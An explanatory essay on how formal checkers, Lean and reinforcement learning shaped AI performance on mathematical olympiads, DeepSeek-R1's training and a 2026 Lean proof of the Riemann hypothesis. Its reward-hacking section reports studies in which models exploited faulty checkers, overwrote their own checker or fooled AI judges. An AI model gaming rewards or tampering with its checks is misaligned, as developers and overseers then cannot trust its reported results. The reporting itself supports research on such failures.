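AlphaProof's network first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which required far more problems than anyone had written in Lean. A Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, producing many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. When Lean confirmed a proof or disproof, its steps became training data, and failed attempts were discarded.

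Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement that the program can try to prove or disprove. A mistranslation would, however, invalidate a contest answer. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main training.

Since only successes become training data, the network learns nothing from a problem it never solves. For very hard problems, Gemini and some simple programs therefore write hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. For Euclid's theorem, one variant might be to prove that there is a prime above 10, and another that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3. AlphaProof trains on the variants it can solve and keeps retrying the original.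 Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

They measured what search and this extra training each add, using 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Experts had already put all of these into Lean:

| Method | Computing per problem | IMO problems solved (%) | Putnam problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
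| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Giving the search 360 times as much computing added 10.5 points on the IMO problems. Training on variants added up to 14.6 more, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search, and the table has no result for plain search with that much. Search gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, it would have reached about 52 percent at 50 TPU-days and 56 percent at 500, only slightly below the results with variants. Search probably levels off before then, so the real advantage of the variants may be larger.

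The evidence for the network's contribution is clearer. After the main training, AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of the IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions of the network couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Lean didn't change, so the improvement came from the network, although Lean's checks had determined which attempts the network learned from.

Hubert and colleagues report no run without Lean. It is hard to see what such a run would consist of, because the network takes Lean goals as input and outputs Lean tactics.

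### The 2024 contest

AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 olympiad, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state many geometry problems, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry2, solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians judged the Lean proofs and gave them full marks. Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

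The conditions were much easier than a contestant's in some ways. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and on problem 5 they were still failing after a day. Some problems ask for an answer before the proof, for instance "find all functions such that...". Gemini 1.5 Pro, using Python, guessed 500 candidate answers for each of these. AlphaProof then quickly refuted 99 percent of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98 percent for problem 2, but only 7 percent for problem 6. So a general language model and a second symbolic tool also contributed to the result.

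Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, where AlphaProof was also weak on past problems. Even after training on variants, it solved only 20 percent of past combinatorics problems, compared with 73 percent in algebra and 76 percent in number theory.

Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, welcomed the result as one of the few AI reports that excited him that year. He correctly described AlphaProof as a language model feeding a search through formal proofs, and noted that symbolic systems had also helped to generate its training data. He objected mainly to the human translators, whose work he called "a kind of cheat". Hubert and colleagues have since reported a side experiment in which their automatic translator correctly formalised problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved, so the human translators may not have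 made much difference to the score.

Marcus also wrote, more generally, that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work", so people would have to abandon them or use them as components of larger systems that can reason. The next olympiad tested this claim quite directly.

### Proofs in prose, 2025

OpenAI's experimental model worked on the 2025 problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet, according to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. It read the official statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's entry, Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think, also worked from the official statements within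 the time limit. Both models solved the first five problems and scored 35 points.

That was the lowest score to earn gold in 2025, and 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, according to Scientific American. DeepMind's 2024 systems had missed gold by one point, so relative to the contestants, the prose models did only slightly better. The conditions changed more, since nobody had to translate the problems and the proofs took hours instead of days. AlphaProof's paper, which appeared four months after the contest, still says that the IMO "has so far remained out of reach for current LLMs".

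The organisers had invited OpenAI to a formal version of the contest, in which it could have used Lean, but it declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language. Its researcher Noam Brown explains this in a post that Willison reproduces in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

Both systems explored many lines of reasoning in parallel, so each still needed a way to choose which proofs to submit. Majority voting, which can select a numerical answer, doesn't work for proofs because two correct proofs may have hardly a sentence in common. OpenAI has not said how its model chose. With no tools available, a neural network presumably did most of the judging.

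OpenAI's researchers recall in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they gave the model a lot of computing power for problem 6 and it returned "no answer". The five proofs it submitted were all correct. Six problems are too few to establish how reliable such a model is, but they show that a language model can sometimes check its own work, and that it can write proofs at this level without a formal checker during the search.

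How much checkers contributed earlier is much less clear. Luong and Lockhart say Gemini's extra training used "theorem-proving data", which may or may not have included formal proofs. DeepMind also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. OpenAI's Wei says the advance was in training on tasks that are hard to verify, whereas much of the earlier reinforcement learning relied on rewards from automatic checks. But The Decoder reports that the same training system also helped produce a model that came second in a programming contest. Computers can score programs automatically, so the model that wrote the proofs may well have learned some of its skill from rewards of that kind.

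Neither company disclosed how many chips it used, so the computing power used cannot be calculated from the four and a half hours. The gap in computing power between AlphaProof, which took days, and Gemini, which took hours, could be smaller or larger than those times suggest.

People made the final check in both cases. IMO coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, and three former medallists hired by OpenAI had to agree on each proof from its model. The graders had no part in finding the proofs, but without them readers would have had no independent confirmation of the results. The IMO confirmed that DeepMind's answers were complete and correct but, as Luong and Lockhart note, did not validate the system that produced them.

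### Lean systems on the same six problems

Two Lean-based systems also attempted the 2025 problems, which allows a fairer comparison than using results from different years. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, fully solved four problems by its deadline, earned 30 points and solved a fifth afterwards. Aristotle, from the American start-up Harmonic, solved five. Neither solved problem 6, and both used a separate engine for geometry.

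On these problems, systems that wrote proofs in Lean solved no more than those that wrote in prose, and using Lean held them back only briefly. Seed-Prover and Aristotle also rely partly on prose. Their language models reason informally about how to divide a problem into smaller claims, which the systems then prove in Lean, whereas AlphaProof's network only proposes the next tactic. Brown rejected a suggestion by Sequoia's interviewer that the 2025 results showed informal checking matching or surpassing formal verification. Wei called the two approaches "orthogonal", and Brown expected general models to work better in combination with formal systems.

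*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* used carefully written prompts, rather than a formal checker, to make ordinary commercial models check and repair their own proofs. Taking the best of 32 solutions from each model gave scores on the 2025 problems of 31.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4 percent for Grok 4 and 38.1 percent for GPT-5. With repeated checking and repair, each model solved five of the six problems.

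Self-criticism had mostly not helped GPT-4 on the planning puzzles, but these newer models could recognise enough of their own mistakes for the same kind of loop to work. The loop, which is also a harness, more than doubled every model's score without a solver or a proof checker. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gain, since the baseline already had 32, though the loop may have used more computation in total.

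Lean systems soon overcame the limitations that AlphaProof had in 2024. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and proves it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it solved all 12 problems on the Putnam contest of December 2025, eight of them within the exam time. A year and a half earlier, AlphaProof had needed days for each of three problems.

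### Perfect scores in 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, both announced full marks of 42 at the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that AI companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu says the rules forbade any human help during the test. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes a message from IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirming Huawei's score.

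Xiaohongshu's own account, as van Weelie (2026) points out in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, describes a special branch of the model inside a harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The company released a different version in August. Some of the coverage reads as though the two results were further victories for pure language models. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributes the score to "the model, dots-note-3.0".

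Huawei's entry was a specialised agent too. It turns a problem into a formal representation, checks intermediate results and calls outside tools for symbolic computation and geometric drawing, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. None of these accounts names Lean or any other proof checker. "Tools to evaluate proofs" could mean a proof checker, a Python interpreter or another language model, and "formal representation" is just as vague. This leaves 2025 as the cleaner test of prose without tools:

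| Year | System | Result | Formal checker during the search | Who or what checked the finished proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 | 28 points | Lean, except in geometry | Lean (AlphaProof's proofs) and two mathematicians |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | No | Three former medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | No | IMO coordinators |
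| 2025 | Seed-Prover | 30 points, later 5 of 6 problems | Lean, except in geometry | Lean and IMO graders |
| 2025 | Aristotle | 5 of 6 problems | Lean, except in geometry | Lean |
| 2026 | Huawei's agent | 42 points | Unclear; it had symbolic tools | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's system | 42 points | Unclear; it had tools for evaluating proofs | IMO graders |

Other laboratories' systems could do about as well by then. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and said all four scored 42. His test was not part of the official grading. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had scored 95.1 percent on the harder part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems. Human experts marked its answers, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026).

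If Das's results are right, a Lean specialist such as Axiom's and a general model both solve every olympiad problem, so the olympiad can no longer distinguish between them. Any remaining advantage of a formal checker would appear only on harder problems, or where no expert is available to grade the proof.

The contest can still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* ran a range of models on the 2026 problems in the same setup. Qwen 3.6 35B, a small open model, scored 16 points, the same as the median human contestant, and GLM 5.2 scored 21. A DeepSeek model reached a gold-medal score. AI models did the grading, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the shared setup can't explain the differences between models. Spending doesn't explain them either, since GLM's run cost $2.39 and DeepSeek's cost 12 cents.

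## DeepSeek-R1: a checker as the training signal

A model that solves problems without tools may still have gained its skill from training in which a symbolic program graded its answers. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with an account of its training. R1 couldn't use a calculator or a search engine, but simple programs checked millions of its answers during training.

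Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe such training in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". In their LLM-Modulo loop, a checker rejects bad plans while the model is in use. R1 uses the checker during training instead, and the model learns to produce answers that the checker would accept. On this account, R1 is a hybrid system, even though it runs without its symbolic part after training.

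### One training step

DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters, and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. R1 added worked examples and further stages, largely to make the output more readable and helpful. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe R1-Zero's training, which repeats four steps:

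1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer or, for a programming task, runs the code on a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning between the required markers, is left out here.)
3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer a score called its advantage: (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
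4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a group has 8 answers, 2 of them right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 8 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

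The program doesn't check the reasoning. A response's advantage applies to all of its tokens, including any mistakes in the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that extra rewards for checkable steps made the reasoning easier to verify but left accuracy about the same.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero mainly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a secondary-school contest with numerical answers. The model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behavior during reinforcement learning.

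A rough calculation shows that the checker can't have supplied much of R1-Zero's mathematical knowledge. Training used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total, and each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the verdicts together would fit in 0.7 megabytes. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. But the checker could pick out the better answers among those the model already wrote, which is still valuable for a model that starts out right about one time in six.

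The checker was also much simpler than AlphaGeometry's engine or Lean, which supplied AlphaProof's rewards. For mathematics, it only had to compare an answer with an answer key. The fuller version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that an older DeepSeek language model wrote programs to generate test cases for some of the programming data. DeepSeek kept the cases that known correct solutions passed and known wrong ones failed.

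### Random rewards

A model can improve even when random rewards replace the checker's verdicts. Shao and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and random rewards by 21.4. Rewarding only the format, or even rewarding wrong answers, also helped.

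Llama and OLMo2, two other model families, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen's gain mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

Random rewards push the model in no particular direction on average, so it is odd that they have any consistent effect. One explanation is a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent either way. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks some of the random decreases but none of the increases, and the model becomes more likely to do what it usually does. Shao and colleagues think that for Qwen2.5-Math this means reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for that model.

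Another explanation is memorization. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of them before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers. On problems that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

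Neither explanation is fully satisfactory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping makes outputs more predictable under random rewards, but that this alone isn't enough to improve the score. It also argues that random rewards can help even when the test problems aren't contaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced even the questions with random tokens. The effect of random-reward training then depended on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and on the model's earlier training. The paper's explanation is that the prompt brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce.

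These results are a warning more about one family of models on older tests than about checkers in general. The warning is still serious, because of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. R1-Zero started from a different model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Training that model with random rewards would show how much of R1-Zero's 62-point gain depended on correct rewards.

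### New abilities or better odds

Even with correct rewards, reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

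An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But with 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model has the higher average, because its chance of solving each problem keeps rising with more attempts, while the trained model can solve only one of the two.

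In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, the score with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that a base model had solved on a test of school mathematics, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and don't go beyond it.

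If that conclusion is right, the model's abilities come from pretraining, and training with the checker makes them reliable. That reliability matters a great deal in practice, because someone who gets 256 answers from a base model still needs a way to find the right one, as the checker did in training. A higher success rate on short problems can also amount to a new ability on long ones. A model that gets each step right 5 percent of the time would complete a ten-step problem about once in 10 trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete it in about 35 percent of attempts.

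Yue and colleagues' evidence is also narrower than their conclusion. They tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters. One of their arguments is that the base model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) confirm the basic pattern in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and partly explain it by the groups in which every answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no right answer about 94 percent of the time, so the model rarely learns from the hardest problems. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points. When Cai and colleagues added three rounds of training that each began with a teacher's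 worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, the share rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The new methods presumably came from the teacher, but reinforcement learning made them usable.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion more directly. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable. The model also stopped solving other problems as training went on, so the total number of solvable problems could fall even while it learned to solve new ones. Training only on the hardest problems raised the total above the base model's on difficult tests.

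However, a base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 0.2 percent per attempt, it has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, and about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256. Some of the newly solvable problems may be of this kind.

Longer training may also help. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues cited in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that the studies often disagree because some base models suit the test tasks better than others.

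Studies of the networks' internals haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and reports that they appear to have been built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two papers could both be right, since they examined different things.

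This evidence doesn't rule out new abilities altogether, but ordinary training with a checker seems to add few.

### The same method on different networks

DeepSeek's own experiments give better evidence about scaling. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked well only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

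Size was not the only thing that mattered. Qwen2-Math-7B is as small as the smaller of the two failures, but Alibaba had trained it specially on mathematics. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these results, among others:

| Starting network | Further training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
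| Qwen2-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, about 10,000 steps | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | Reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of R1's answers | 72.6 |

The first three rows use the same general method for a similar number of steps, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the networks. The networks differ in both size and pretraining data, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Either way, it supports the view that a checker helps a better pretrained model more.

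The last row shows how another model can learn R1's skill without a checker in its own training. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter network on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1-style reasoning, and it did far better than the same network trained with reinforcement learning instead. The checker still contributed indirectly, because checks had filtered much of the reasoning in those examples. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, clearly extended what a small model could solve.

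There is less evidence on how reinforcement learning itself scales with computing power. R1-Zero was still improving late in its run, and its score jumped after step 8,200, when its developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per question in training from 8 to 32. This slightly improved the trained model's results when it was allowed many attempts, but it still did worse than the base model. These are individual training runs, so they can't be used to predict what a tenfold increase in computing power would bring, as the scaling law for pretraining can.

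### Reward hacking

A model in training learns whatever the checker rewards, which may not be what the developers wanted. The specification for the faulty factoring task described earlier did not rule out 1 as a factor, so a model rewarded by that checker could learn to answer "1 times the number" every time and never need to factor anything. Satisfying the check without doing the task is called reward hacking.

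Not every error in a checker leads to this. Suppose it accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − f − m

As long as J is positive, right answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model should learn, only more slowly. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered J to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. The formula doesn't fully predict whether a model will learn, since Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 percent of rewards were reversed.

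Checker errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6 percent of its answers right, compared with 85.6 percent after training with a clean checker. When the checker accepted these wrong answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit the error. In another study, the checker was a language model that tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:".

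Guo and colleagues avoided neural checkers for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because they had seen this kind of exploitation in large training runs. Rule-based checkers are safer, but they can be incomplete. An automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model with access to its own checker may also overwrite it. In one experiment with such access, the small model Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9 percent of its attempts and actually solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

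Frontier models also exploit faulty graders. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of scripts that grade how well models use tools, in which the exploit rate ranged from 0 to 22.3 percent across 13 models. Tightening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models still completed as many tasks. These figures are for finished models, so we can't tell from them how much of the cheating came from faulty rewards in training.

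### Work that no program can check

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to check automatically. For helpfulness and safety, it used neural reward models trained on labelled examples. It included the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

A common alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade each answer. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak judge graded medical answers this way. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without seeing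 the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78 percent of the prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric properly, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

Judges that write out their reasoning are harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. In one study, a model trained with such a judge learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it, and won 89.6 percent of its comparisons on a creative-writing test. In another study, judges that were right at least 92 percent of the time improved the model, while those that were right at most 81 percent of the time made it worse than before training.

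Developers can also reward the answer the model gives most often, without using a judge. This works surprisingly well at first. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. In one run, the most common answer was right for only 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the most common answer and so rightly earned no reward. In longer runs on larger collections of problems, however, models learned to give the same answer consistently, whether or not it was right. In one case, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while the reward kept rising.

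A little outside checking prevents much of this. In one experiment, the most common answer earned a reward only if the system could also prove it in Lean. One model averaged 35.4 percent over nine tests, almost the same as the 35.6 percent it reached with an answer key. But the system first had to translate each answer into a formal statement, and about 15 percent of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

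## The Riemann hypothesis: what Claude did and what Lean did

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof. He had found it with the company's model Claude and released it only as Lean code, so mathematicians had to rely on a Lean check.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about the zeta function. For complex numbers s with a real part greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

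ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros govern how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate, and the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on that error, roughly √x. Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

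### From August to November

Anthropic had already reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent. The paper, Claude (2026), credits the argument to the model and the guidance to Jarred Sumner, who posed the problem. It separately credits Eric Easley with orchestrating a Lean version.

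The successful attempt began with a result from a rival, OpenAI, that used a tool called the Stepanov determinant. Alpöge's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians had already used Stepanov's method to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, where the task is to count the points on a curve. The method constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones separately, so if it has an m-fold zero at each point, there are at most d/m points. With d = 1,000 and m = 20, for example, there are at most 50.

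This is hard to imitate with whole numbers, because one detects a repeated zero by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge credits himself with the plan to get around this. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

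His example concerns theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. The toy setting had led the two of them to consider chains of these lifts, in which each lift represents one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over primes up to X. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge says there were tens of such contributions and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

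The rest of the route is easier to outline, and *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) maps it in three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts, along with much other number theory, give an upper bound of about √x for certain weighted sums over primes. The bound holds throughout some ranges of x that start as late as one likes.
2. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would push such a sum above the bound somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
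3. Apart from the trivial ones, zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second step rules out. Only 1/2 is left.

Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step.

Anthropic was already using Lean during the failed attempt in August, so its availability can't explain why the later attempt succeeded. By the later attempt, Alpöge was guiding the work, OpenAI had published useful ideas, and the model may also have improved. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

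### The release

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts, but no paper. He had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Maier reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the archive is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the files contain everything the archive claims to prove, and the other 175,185 only support them.

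Most of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

Even so, people are far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of several AI models. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, but it doesn't fully prove any of them. For those, a reader still has to rely on the Lean code.

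### Where Lean came in

Lean certified the finished proof, but the public record doesn't show whether it also guided the search for the argument. Marcus had asked the same question about OpenAI's results in October. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the arguments came first, as does the separate credit for the Lean version of the August paper.

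Lean must have done more than a final check, because 17 million lines would almost certainly not all be right the first time. Even if Claude had a 99.999 percent chance of getting each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas right, it would have had only about a 0.03 percent chance of getting them all right. Lean presumably rejected many steps while Claude was writing the code, and Claude then repaired them. Most such repairs leave the outline of an argument unchanged. Occasionally a lemma turns out to be false and the plan has to change, but we can't tell whether that happened here without a log of the work.

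Even if Lean contributed nothing to the ideas, the result probably couldn't have been accepted so quickly without it, because the author can't explain the whole proof and no referee could read its 250,000 pages.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a guide to interpreting claims that "the proof is checked in Lean". He helps to maintain Mathlib. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI wrote:

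1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 21 November, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four.

Only people can answer the first question. Buzzard gives an example of Lean code that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But the code uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This kind of mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. Making the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with a real part greater than 1, the proof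 would be short, because there are no such zeros.

Alpöge's code uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had formalised the zeta function for Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project, including the statement of the hypothesis. The definition predates the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make their task easier.

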